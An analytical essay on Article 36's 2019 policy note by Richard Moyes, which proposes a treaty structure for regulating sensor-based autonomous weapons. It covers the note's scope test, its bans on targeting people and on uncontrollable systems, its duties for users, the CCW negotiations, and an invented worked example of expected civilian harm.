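# Article 36's 2019 framework of policy questions for regulating autonomous weapons

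## What the 2019 note is and what problem it addressed

*Autonomy in weapons systems: mapping a structure for regulation through specific policy questions* is a three-page policy note about autonomous weapons, which, once someone has activated them, use sensors to find and strike a target without a further human decision. Richard Moyes wrote the note, and the British non-profit Article 36 published it in November 2019. Moyes outlines a possible treaty with a broad scope, two prohibitions, and duties for every system it does not prohibit. He also offers twelve questions for finding out a government's position, as a resource for national policy work.

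### The organisation and the talks in Geneva

Moyes and Thomas Nash had campaigned together against cluster bombs. Nash told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that they founded Article 36 because they could find no existing organisation that would let them work on any weapon that needed attention. They founded it in 2011, according to Nash's author profile on openDemocracy. According to the organisation's entry on the recruitment site CharityJob, its name refers to article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review new weapons.

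Moyes worked on explosive weapons before he turned to autonomous ones. According to his Article 36 biography, he worked on bomb-disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, was director of policy at Landmine Action and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. Until 2024 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The note is therefore a campaigner's proposal, and much of its reasoning starts from the example of mines.

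The governments he wanted to reach had been discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) led the discussion from 2017. Any party may propose a new protocol, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). But the parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposed protocol.

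That rule rests more on habit than on text. Delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote, and later meetings followed the precedent. IFSH, a Hamburg peace research institute, points out in *Majorities, Not Consensus* that the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that the parties were free to choose another procedure. In 2024, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* still criticized states for interpreting consensus as a veto.

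By late 2019 the participants had not agreed on what they were discussing. France and Germany had told the group in April 2018 that its subject was fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. In August 2018 Switzerland argued that a weapon could be simple and "unintelligent" in design and still highly autonomous in its critical functions. Moyes set the two statements side by side in *Target profiles*, a discussion paper Article 36 published in August 2019.

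*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's account for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes further disagreement over how to define LAWS. India suggested treating the capacity to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, but Costa Rica and Peru found that too restrictive. At a late-night session in August 2019, the Russian delegation denied that autonomy was a key characteristic, since many existing weapons have it. The chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, recorded in his addendum to the *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) that delegations even disagreed on whether they needed a definition to make progress.

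A definition limited to future machines would exclude every weapon already in service, and Moyes thought some states probably resisted a broader one because they feared a new law would cover their own arsenals. The term "human control" was nearly as contentious. The US delegation preferred "human judgement" and insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report. States also disagreed about what the talks should produce. Many wanted a binding instrument, France and Germany wanted a political declaration, and Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States saw no need for further law.

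### The eleven Guiding Principles

In November 2019, the CCW parties agreed on eleven Guiding Principles. Ten dated from 2018, and the GGE added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Other principles cover weapon reviews, protection against hacking and acquisition by terrorists, and avoiding describing the technology in human terms. The last affirms that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

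Moyes went through the list paragraph by paragraph in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). No state had argued that IHL did not apply, he wrote, so affirming that it did only rebutted a straw man. The text also left out human rights law, which matters whenever someone uses a weapon outside the conduct of hostilities. The principle on weapon reviews repeated an existing treaty obligation. But he found the new principle on human-machine interaction useful, if only as a placeholder, because it linked that interaction to legal compliance and recognised that the operational context matters. He also saw some value in the reminder that accountability stays with people, since even some opponents of these weapons wrote as though machines had legal duties.

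The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) responded more warmly, welcoming the group's progress and the additional principle. The two reactions are compatible. The principles commit states to human responsibility, and their drafters meant them as guidance for further work, but nobody could use them to tell a permissible weapon from an impermissible one. *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019), Article 36's announcement of the note, traced this gap to procedure, because a consistent structure requires political choices that could not gain consensus under the CCW's rules as states then interpreted them.

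### Structure first, definitions later

Moyes proposed that states agree on the shape of the regulation before defining autonomy, rather than after. They would first settle what falls within the regulation, what sort of thing it prohibits, and what it requires of everything else. Formal definitions and the drafting of rules could wait until enough participants shared that shape. Participants would start by looking at how a system functions and what people must understand and manage in order to control it.

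Moyes did not expect every state to take part. The announcement called for movement in 2020 by "a sufficient group" of states, international organisations and NGOs, and expressly did not ask for consensus. Moyes did not specify how large a group would be sufficient. He knew one precedent at first hand, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which grew out of a separate negotiation called the Oslo process. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin were cautious about repeating it. Such a process needs a state to lead it politically and pay for it, and at the end of 2019 they could not tell which state that might be.

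Postponing the definitions does not end the dispute over scope, because a government that wants to regulate only futuristic machines can object to a broad structure just as it objected to a broad definition. Moyes replied that every narrower proposal describes a part of his broad category, so its supporters can argue for their boundary inside the structure. Germany, for example, had wanted to confine the talks to systems that pursue no pre-defined set of goals. In *Target profiles*, Moyes suggested that this description would serve better as a line of regulation than as the limit of the discussion. His reply should satisfy states that can accept some rules for existing weapons, but it offers little to those that want none. Trying to agree on definitions first has also been slow. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version of a working draft, shows only provisional consensus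 on how to characterise these weapons.

### How the weapons work: sensors, force and target profiles

Moyes defined his category without relying on the word "autonomy", using what he had called the sensor-analysis-force process in *Target profiles*. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force at a particular time and place if the result meets certain conditions. A person starts the process, which runs within limits of space and time, but nobody intervenes between the sensing and the strike. Moyes argued that all sides in the dispute over definitions had weapons of this kind in mind, whether they called them automatic or autonomous.

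With most traditional weapons, the user chooses a "where and when". A gunner, for example, fires a shell at the place and moment they judge the target will be present, and the shell needs no description of the target. A sensor-based system instead applies force to a "what", meaning something that matches a target description. Naval mines, landmines, missile-defence systems, certain guided missiles and some anti-armour munitions already work this way. A missile that homes in on a radar signal falls outside this category if its operator selected the signal, even though its sensors guide it to the point of impact.

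A sensor-based system needs a target profile, which is an encoded description of what to strike. The profile sets the conditions under which the system will apply force, and it can contain only what the sensors can register, such as weight, the heat-shape of a vehicle, or an acoustic or radar signature.

A landmine shows the idea at its simplest. In a common type of anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate, a spring does the "analysis", and the target profile is any weight greater than about 10 kg. The designer intends the mine for enemy soldiers, but it will also explode under a civilian, an animal or a vehicle. An anti-vehicle mine can work the same way with a threshold of about 150 kg. Its profile is narrower because fewer things press that hard, but it does not reliably exclude people. Moyes cites 2001 research for Landmine Action in which sports scientists at Loughborough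 University found that a skipping child can easily exert a downward force of more than 150 kg.

The weapon therefore registers only what matches its profile, which differs from what the commander means to hit. The difference may be small, as with a system tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, or very large, as with the anti-personnel mine. Either way, regulators can ask specific questions about what the profile contains, whether it can change during use, and whether the user knows what else will match it. Negotiators had already debated a similar problem in talks on the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and later in the CCW. They argued about anti-handling devices and sensitive fuzes because either could make a mine meant for vehicles respond to much the same things as one meant for people.

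### From meaningful human control to the twelve questions

The note condenses more than six years of Article 36's work on what it named "meaningful human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), the organisation's critique of British policy, called for a legal duty to keep each individual attack under meaningful human control. This would be a positive obligation rather than a prohibition. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine paper described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and one that could be legal. Article 36 also looked at weapons already in service, such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns. It observed that the case for their lawfulness depends on an operator who understands how the sensor works and who controls where and for how long it operates,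 two conditions that the 2019 note turns into duties.

Three years later Article 36 (2016) set out two premises for meaningful human control. A machine that applies force with no human control is broadly considered unacceptable, and a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without understanding, does not exercise substantive control. The organisation answered critics who found "meaningful" vague by saying that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spelled out what control consists of. As elements of control, it proposed predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. It also tied control to the single attack, the unit to which legal judgements under IHL apply, and warned that autonomy could stretch "an attack" over so much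 space and time that those judgements would become meaningless.

Moyes raised the technical side in a statement to the GGE on 26 March 2019. In it, Article 36 (2019) took up the term "target profile", which another delegation had just used, and asked whether some ways of describing a target to a sensor might be unacceptable in themselves. *Target profiles*, released in August, built on that statement, as Moyes (2019) explained at the time in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*.

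The August paper is several times as long as the November note and ends with nearly the same twelve questions, in the same order. Most of the changes are in the wording. In the November questions, "systems" mostly replaces "target profiles", and "human users" replaces "human commanders". The phrase that opens each set of questions referred in August to systems that "use target profiles" and in November to systems that "process sensor inputs", with no further human involvement. An official can therefore answer most of the questions without first learning Moyes's vocabulary, and "users" includes more people than "commanders". However, one question still mentions target profiles, and the explanatory text still uses "commander".

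One change goes beyond wording, because the November note contains only a ban on targeting people. In August Moyes had also listed a weaker alternative, which would have allowed targeting people where users had effectively excluded civilians from the area. He refers to Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) for the reasons behind the ban. This companion note by Maya Brehm describes the weapons in almost the same terms and argues that nobody should use them against human beings.

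### The three parts and the two sets of questions

The finished framework fits in a small table.

| Part | What Moyes proposes | How the questions test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Regulate all sensor-based systems: weapons that apply force on the basis of sensor data, with no human evaluating that data or setting the time and place of force | No question |
| Prohibitions | Ban systems that target people, and systems too complex in their functioning for meaningful human control | Five kinds of system or situation, which a state calls acceptable or unacceptable |
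| Duties | For all other systems in scope, require users to understand them and to control the area and duration of their use | Seven assertions about human duties, which a state calls reasonable or not |

The note is a set of policy questions, not a draft treaty. It has no articles or formal definitions, and Moyes acknowledged that even the boundary of the broad category would need careful drafting. Several governments maintained that existing law was sufficient, and he invited them to say how they thought that law answered the questions. If two of these governments gave different answers, it would be hard for them to keep maintaining that the law was sufficient.

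The opening words of each set limit the questions to systems that process sensor inputs to determine where and when to apply force. This broad scope is built in, and none of them covers whether a state accepts it. That keeps a conversation with officials away from the old dispute about autonomy. But a government could answer all twelve questions and still oppose a treaty that covers mines and missile-defence systems, so anyone using the framework has to establish the government's position on scope separately, from its statements and proposals.

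## Setting the scope and deciding what to prohibit

Users of the framework first decide which weapons it covers, then which of those to ban. Under Article 36's test, a weapon is in scope if it meets three conditions: it applies force based on sensor data, no human evaluates that data, and no human sets the time and place of the strike. A weapon in scope will be either prohibited or subject to a set of duties.

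### The scope test applied to four weapons

An aimed artillery shell is out of scope because the gunner chooses the place and moment of the strike. In *Target profiles*, Article 36's August 2019 paper, Moyes excludes even shells with a sensor that sets off the explosion, because the shell's trajectory makes the sensor reading inevitable, so the reading has no influence on what the shell hits. But the same gun can also fire munitions that are in scope, such as SMArt 155 and BONUS rounds, which release submunitions that strike objects whose heat and shape fit the profile of an armoured vehicle. With these rounds, the gunner chooses only an area, and the sensors determine which objects in it the submunitions hit.

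A missile that a person has locked onto a chosen ship meets two of the conditions. It relies on sensor data, and nobody fixes the exact time and place of impact, because the ship may move. However, a person has looked at the data and picked out that ship, so the missile is out of scope. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) draws the same boundary, under which autonomy in "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous. A treaty would need careful drafting here, because Moyes does not specify how closely the person has to look. An operator might spend a minute or half a second approving a target that software has highlighted on a screen.

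A naval mine is in scope because the crew that lays it does not choose the time or which ship will set it off, and Moyes lists naval mines among his existing examples. A literal reading leaves some doubt, since the crew does choose the place. A later Article 36 web page, *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems*, fits mines better because it describes systems that match sensor inputs to a target profile after their "activation, emplacement, or deployment".

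The last case is a missile-defence gun such as the Phalanx, which militaries have long used defensively (Heller, 2023). In automatic operation, it fires at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. An operator usually watches and can stop it, but the Phalanx is in scope because no one evaluates the data before it fires. The US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as typical, also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

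### The case for a narrower scope

France and Germany had an interest in limiting the subject in 2018 to fully autonomous weapons that did not yet exist, but they also had an argument for doing so. Germany told the GGE that a proper distinction between automation and autonomy was essential, and that autonomy would mainly come from algorithm-based information processing. Governments that drew this distinction regarded automatic weapons as more predictable. In their view, the problems of a mine or a Phalanx are familiar, and there is no reason to reopen them in a treaty about new technology.

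Moyes agreed that predictability matters, but he wanted to deal with it inside the broad category by turning Germany's criterion, the absence of pre-defined goals, into a ban on target profiles that change during use. Germany would have to give up its definition, but it had some reason to accept because its stated aim, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on Agreement of Guiding Principles* (2019), was a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons.

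In a letter about French policy, Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted officials as saying that the government "cannot ban something that does not exist". France could therefore insist that the talks cover only future weapons, then reject a treaty because those weapons did not exist yet. Britain's position had a similar effect. Its defence ministry once defined autonomous systems as ones "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think this definition served a political aim, and recommend definitions that do not depend on whether a weapon already exists.

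Lundgren and Wood also object to a broad scope. They argue that a definition based on selecting and engaging targets without further intervention covers landmines and missile interceptors as well as armed drones. It could even cover a combat dog, or a chatbot that picks out social-media users and posts messages to them. They would start from a basic definition and add terms to suit each purpose. Moyes's test excludes the dog and the chatbot, because a dog is not a machine that analyses sensor data and a message is not force. It still covers both mines and drones, which Lundgren and Wood say raise different problems. But they concede that breadth may be useful for establishing fundamental norms and discussing basic concerns about control. Moyes used a broad scope for those purposes and then immediately divided the category.

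The debate has since moved closer to Moyes's position. The GGE's 2026 definition, as Lundgren and Wood report it, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator, and it does not require them to be futuristic. Unlike Moyes's test, it includes only systems that can do this in a way that results in loss of life. In *Targeting people*, Article 36's companion note of November 2019, Maya Brehm had warned against relying on lethality, because weapons aimed at objects can kill people inside or near them, and weapons can injure without killing. Lundgren and Wood still find the definition too broad, because many systems meant only for objects can cause deaths, for example when debris falls on an inhabited area.

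The claim that these weapons belong to the future has also become less credible. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points to the wide use of increasingly autonomous systems in the war between Russia and Ukraine. A government that still wants a narrow scope must now explain why particular weapons in use should not be regulated, which is a harder case to make than the one France and Germany made in 2018.

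### The five acceptability questions

Moyes proposes two bans, one on using sensors to identify people as targets and one on systems too complex to control. He tests a government's view of these bans by asking whether five kinds of system or situation are acceptable. The table paraphrases these questions and sets out what follows from each answer.

| System or situation | What "acceptable" commits a state to | What "unacceptable" commits a state to |
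|---|---|---|
| The system identifies people as targets by human biometrics | Allowing sensors to pick out people, and showing how users would spare civilians and surrendering soldiers | Banning at least those systems that recognise targets by their human bodies |
| The system identifies groups of people as targets by perceived race, gender or age | Treating such traits as grounds for attack | Banning these profiles, while possibly allowing other ways of targeting people |
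| The characteristics of possible targets can change after activation, and no human certifies the change | Letting a weapon strike under conditions that nobody has approved | Keeping the target profile fixed during use unless a person approves a change |
| Users know what the system is meant to strike, but not the physical characteristics that will trigger it | Relying on a recognition process that users cannot inspect | Ruling out current machine learning wherever it leaves users in this position |
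| Users do not know what else the system might strike | Allowing attacks whose risk to civilians the user cannot estimate | Finding out what else can trigger the system, and telling its users |

A government could call all five unacceptable and still reject the ban on targeting people, because it might read "biometrics" narrowly. In August, Moyes explained in brackets that the term meant the target is "simply being human". The November question lacks that explanation, so an official might take the term to mean face recognition and still accept a weapon that targets anyone carrying a rifle, which Moyes's ban would cover. An interviewer should therefore ask directly whether sensors may ever identify people as targets, whatever the characteristic.

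The question about race, gender and age is a fallback. A state that bans all targeting of people would not need it, as Moyes acknowledged in August, but a state that refuses the ban would find this narrower rule hard to oppose. He thought the rule necessary because IHL does not explicitly exclude such traits as a way to identify combatants in international armed conflict. He also cited reports that US officials had counted military-age men killed by drones as combatants, and reasoned that someone might build a weapon that classifies living people the same way. The question covers systems that identify people by these traits, but a profile built from skewed training data could unintentionally have the same effect. In August Moyes had suggested a rule against that too.

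### The ban on targeting people

Brehm begins with the risk of striking the wrong people. IHL permits direct attacks on fighters, and on civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds. She argues that sensors cannot reliably identify who falls into these categories, because that requires a judgement about the circumstances. Detecting a firearm would not be enough to show that its holder may be attacked, even combined with data on clothing, gestures and location.

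The ICRC gives examples that show how little information a sensor might have for judging a person's intent. A civilian stealing weapons from a military base loses legal protection during the act if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may move much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree about whether a white flag signals surrender or a request to negotiate.

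Defenders of these weapons answer that humans make mistakes too. According to Stop Killer Robots, French officials suggested that autonomous weapons might be more accurate than human-controlled ones. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reports a similar claim from proponents, who expect the weapons to reduce civilian harm and human suffering. If they are right, a ban would lead to more deaths.

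Schmitt (2013) makes a legal reply in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, which criticises the Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity*. He distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A rifle remains lawful although a soldier can shoot a civilian with it. By the same reasoning, a sentry gun is not unlawful on a closed stretch of front just because it would be dangerous in a crowded town. Moyes conceded part of this in August, when he wrote that existing rules might permit systems that target people where users had effectively excluded civilians.

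Excluding civilians does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, however. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It adds that large-scale use of systems that cannot recognise surrender could amount to denial of quarter, the crime of fighting so as to leave no survivors. This is a strong argument against using them on most battlefields, but it does not show that every possible use is unlawful. A complete ban would therefore add a rule to IHL as well as clarifying it, and its supporters need reasons beyond the weapons' error rate.

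Brehm's second argument concerns the remedies for error. If a weapon cannot tell who is a lawful target, its users may clear everyone out of an area and treat whoever remains as a target. She calls this a "work-around" and warns that people inside the zone would then have to show that they are not targets, although IHL presumes that they are civilians in case of doubt. The other remedy is better software, such as the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. She dismisses this as an imaginary "techno-fix" that treats legal judgement as computation. This objection is less convincing, because recognition technology can improve and tests could show how often it errs. But the shift in the burden would remain a problem even with good software, because a weapon programmed not to attack anyone displaying a recognised sign of protection would still endanger people who cannot display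 one.

Her third argument objects to the process by which the person dies, so greater accuracy would not answer it. A soldier who has a lawful target in view may still decide not to shoot, but programming a target profile in advance removes that choice. Nobody considers the individual at the time, and afterwards nobody may be able to explain why the weapon struck that person. She sees this as a denial of human dignity, for soldiers as much as for civilians. Shany raises a related worry that even weapons that comply strictly with IHL might conflict with the humanitarian ethos behind it.

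A sceptic can reply that a gunner shelling a trench does not consider the individuals in it either. Brehm's argument therefore depends on the difference between deciding to strike that trench now and releasing a weapon to strike whoever later fits a description. Readers who find that difference morally important will want the ban even if the weapons become very precise. Those who care only about who gets hurt will want evidence on error rates, which could change their minds.

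The bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers are precedents for rules that protect people but not objects. Moyes directs the ban at profiles meant to identify people, so a system that destroys a tank and kills its crew could remain lawful. A German army paper of October 2019 had suggested limiting the ban to "lethal" anti-personnel systems, leaving out weapons with several purposes and those that use less-lethal force. Brehm replied that a ban on anti-personnel systems would not be enough, because many of the same objections apply to weapons aimed at objects, although such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances.

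### Profiles that change and targets nobody foresaw

The question of whether a weapon's target profile may change after activation should be the easiest for most governments. A commander judges the legality of an attack before launching the weapon, and if the profile then changes, that judgement was based on conditions that no longer apply. Moyes foresaw that a state could try to get round this by approving the capacity to change at the weapon's legal review, then maintaining that later changes did not alter the system. He thought this would defeat the purpose of a review, because what counts as a target is central to understanding the weapon. He allowed changes between uses, provided that someone approves the new profile and the commander understands it.

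Lundgren and Wood reach a similar result from the opposite direction. They object that definitions requiring an autonomous weapon to learn during use are prejudicial, because such a system almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces need before fielding it. On their account, a government that answers "unacceptable" gives up no weapon it could lawfully have used.

A government would also find it hard to defend users who do not know what else a weapon might strike. Moyes gives the example of a system that recognises the heat of vehicle engines. If its developers test it only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it targets armoured vehicles, the commander does not know that it might also strike buses. Without this knowledge, the commander cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, as the rule of proportionality requires. The ICRC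 regards activating a weapon without such knowledge as an indiscriminate attack under existing law. A state that claims existing law is sufficient should therefore have little trouble answering "unacceptable" here, and can then explain how it tests for unintended targets.

### Sorting real weapons

Article 36 later turned the structure into an illustrated leaflet and sorted several systems, "real or imagined", into its categories. *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems* starts with the broad scope, rules out systems that target people, then rules out those that nobody can effectively control, and leaves the rest subject to duties.

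The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, falls under the ban on targeting people only "in automatic mode", when it fires upon sensing a person. If an operator examines the image and orders each shot, the gun is out of scope because a human evaluates the sensor data. Since the ban applies to how the gun is used, an inspector could not tell from the hardware whether its owner complies.

Brimstone, an anti-tank missile, can be released into a targeting area to destroy objects with particular signatures. It targets objects and not people, so the first ban does not apply to it. Article 36 also expects its users to be able to predict its behaviour well enough, so it places Brimstone among the weapons subject to duties. The Phalanx is in the same category because it fires at missiles in a way that militaries already know how to manage. The Terminator, included as a joke, would be prohibited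 on both grounds.

The framework would leave many existing weapons in service, which may reassure governments worried about their arsenals. But the sorting depends heavily on facts that the leaflet does not supply. For example, Brimstone would remain acceptable only if its users know what else in the area shares a tank's signature, and Article 36 gives no test results for the missile.

### Machine-learned target profiles

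If Brimstone's manufacturer replaced the missile's programmed signatures with a neural network trained on thousands of examples of tanks, Article 36's leaflet would place it among the prohibited systems, even though the missile, its intended targets and its launch procedure would otherwise be the same. This is because Article 36 gives profiles constructed through machine learning as an example of "black box" systems that users could not sufficiently control.

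The wording of the 2019 note is less sweeping. In it, Article 36 objects to profiles built by machine learning "such that" commanders do not know which characteristics will trigger force, and so cannot assess what would produce a false positive, a strike on something that is not the intended target. On this reading, Article 36 does not object to machine learning itself, and a machine-learned profile could be lawful if its users understood what triggers it. In the acceptability question, Article 36 gives "current" neural networks as an example of the problem, which leaves room for later ones that people can explain.

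It is harder to settle how much understanding would be enough. In August Moyes accepted that a commander need not know the specific sensor values, so long as testers had identified what triggers the weapon and explained it in practical terms. If the weapon uses a programmed heat profile, testers can examine its conditions and list other things that meet them. They may have no such list for a neural network, because the features that trigger it might not resemble a tank in any way a human could perceive. Testers can still measure how often the network errs on the examples they try, but they cannot be sure that the battlefield will resemble those examples, particularly when an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors.

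The legal scholar Joshua Hughes examined the use of deep learning, which relies on many-layered neural networks, for target recognition. He found that such algorithms can appear to work as intended when they do not, and that they cannot comprehend context. He argues that fully autonomous weapons should not use them unless developers can make them explainable and able to understand the context of targeting decisions. But he also found that their use could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances. His position supports the note's conditional objection better than the leaflet's outright ban. The ICRC also judges the effect rather than the technique. It considers using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain tantamount to firing blind.

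Accuracy provides the best argument against an outright ban. A weapon whose network separates tanks from tractors might strike fewer civilian vehicles than one using a crude heat profile that matches both. Under the leaflet, a state could use the cruder weapon, subject to duties, but not the more accurate one. Moyes's reasoning suggests the answer that a commander who knows a weapon will strike warm tractors can keep it away from farms, but nobody can take precautions against an error they cannot anticipate. This answer is persuasive where the network's errors are serious and unpredictable, but less so if repeated tests in realistic conditions show that the errors are rare and reveal where they occur.

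For weapons in use in 2025 and 2026, the first thing to establish is what the neural network does. The ICRC lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among current military trends. In November 2026 the director of Stop Killer Robots said that armed forces were deploying autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. That phrase covers quite different arrangements:

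- If software highlights a vehicle and a person examines the image before choosing to strike it, a human has evaluated the data and the weapon is out of scope.
- If a drone pilot picks a vehicle and the network only keeps the drone on course towards it, the drone resembles the locked missile and is also out of scope.
- If a loitering munition, which circles an area until a target appears, uses the network to select a vehicle and strike it without further human input, it is in scope and the two readings diverge.

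The leaflet's reading would prohibit the loitering munition. Under the note, the munition's owner could try to show that users know what triggers it and what else it may hit. Neither reading restricts the first two arrangements, which creates an incentive to add nominal human approval to a munition that would otherwise break the rule. A strict ban on machine learning would strengthen that incentive, so it would need an equally strict definition of human evaluation.

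A government that fields such munitions will probably want to say that users need not know the triggering characteristics but must know what else the weapon might strike. Moyes would doubt that it can hold both positions, since he thought it was very hard for users to know the second without knowing the first. Others can test the government's answer by asking which civilian objects its testers put in front of the sensor, in what conditions, and what they told the people who launch the weapon.

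## Setting duties for the systems that remain

Under the framework, armed forces could keep weapons that fall under neither ban, such as the Brimstone missile and the Phalanx gun, but only if they accept certain duties. Users still do not know exactly where and when such a weapon will apply force, or what will match its target profile. Article 36 argues that both uncertainties make it harder to foresee harm to civilians, reduce it and judge whether it is lawful.

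A broad target profile and a wide search area each add to the uncertainty the other creates. A broad profile matters little on an empty stretch of sea, and the size of the area matters less if hardly anything else in it shares the target's signature. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper on weapon reviews, therefore suggested that a system with broad target profiles might need tighter limits on area and time than one with narrow profiles.

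### The attack as the unit of legal judgement

The main IHL rules on targeting apply to each "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Attackers must direct force only at military targets (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to avoid harming civilians (precautions). The attack is easy to identify when a soldier fires an aimed shell, but a munition might circle for six hours and strike eight vehicles in different towns. If that is one attack, the commander makes a single legal judgement for all eight strikes.

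In Article 36's August 2019 paper, Moyes wrote that a system should not go from one attack to the next without a new human legal decision, and that users should not merge several distinct military objectives into one.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and ends. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, holds that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that fits its target profile. Others say the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The ICRC also dates the attack from activation, but it counts each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack. Several states assess military advantage for the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for linked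 strikes, such as those on the radars of one air-defence system, provided that together they form a finite event.

### The seven assertions

The table paraphrases the assertions and links each one to an uncertainty and a legal duty.

| Assertion | Uncertainty it limits | Legal duty it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Users are fully responsible for verifying the risk to civilians | What will match the profile | Verifying targets and assessing civilian harm |
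| No use where civilian and military objects that both match are intermingled | What will match the profile | Avoiding indiscriminate attacks |
| Users control the area of the search | Where force will occur | Distinction and proportionality, which depend on what is in the area |
| Users control the duration of the search | When force will occur | The same two duties, as people and vehicles move |
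| Users make the legal judgement close enough in time to the search | When force will occur | Taking precautions on the basis of current information |
| Users set the number of times the system can apply force in one attack | Both, since each strike repeats them | Proportionality |
| Users understand the weapon's effects | Neither, but it helps users foresee the harm wherever force occurs | Proportionality and the choice of weapon |

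The first assertion concerns how far users may trust the machine. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. In Article 36's August paper, Moyes argued that planners cannot meet this duty by assuming that the weapon will recognise civilians later. For example, he thought users of a weapon that deactivates itself when it detects an ambulance should assess the risk as if this feature might fail, because ambulances vary and their markings are not always visible. He was less worried about a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided that the crew does not supervise it less closely as a result.

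The rule on intermingling is the most concrete of the seven because it forbids some uses outright. The ICRC reaches a similar result under existing law, where it regards activating a weapon against troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. Moyes cited a precedent in the CCW's rules for certain landmines, which require a marked, monitored and fenced area that keeps civilians out, but he noted that fences decay and guards flee. The rule doesn't specify how much mixing is too much, for example whether one bus on a road full of tanks would be enough to forbid an attack.

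The limits on area and duration apply only to the weapon's search for targets. A missile might fly a hundred kilometres but search only over the last two. Timing needs its own rule because even a short search can be based on an old judgement. If a commander approves a ten-minute search on Monday and the weapon begins it on Thursday, trucks that were carrying soldiers may be carrying civilians again.

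None of the seven assertions requires users to supervise the weapon or be able to stop it, even though Article 36 had proposed in 2017 that reviewers ask whether a commander could deactivate a system or change its settings after launch. In August 2019 Moyes treated intervention as one way to limit duration. A government could therefore accept all seven assertions and still field a munition that nobody can recall, although IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack if they learn it would be unlawful.

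The last two assertions concern the amount of force. Each additional strike brings another chance of a wrong match, so users should set the number of strikes. They should also know what the weapon does on impact, because a warhead that throws fragments across a wide area endangers more bystanders than a single projectile. Since users do not know where the weapon will strike, they have to consider the surroundings of every place it might hit. Britain told the GGE in March 2019 that new technology could offer lower-yield and more precise weapons for use in towns. Moyes replied in Article 36's August paper that there were no clear limits on how much explosive force states might consider permissible in sensor-targeted systems.

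### An illustrative calculation

Moyes's example of a weapon that seeks the heat of vehicle engines can show how these limits work. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that the search area contains 5 military and 15 civilian vehicles, all with warm engines. The weapon cannot tell them apart, is equally likely to strike any of them, and never strikes the same one twice. The expected number of civilian vehicles struck, meaning the average over many such attacks, is:

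number of shots × civilian vehicles ÷ all vehicles

One shot gives 1 × 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. The other rows show the results for more shots, a smaller area or a longer search.

| Attack | Military vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Expected military vehicles struck | Expected civilian vehicles struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shot | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Four shots | 5 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
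| Four shots in a smaller area around the military vehicles | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Four shots at the end of a two-hour search, with 10 more civilian vehicles arriving each hour | 5 | 35 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

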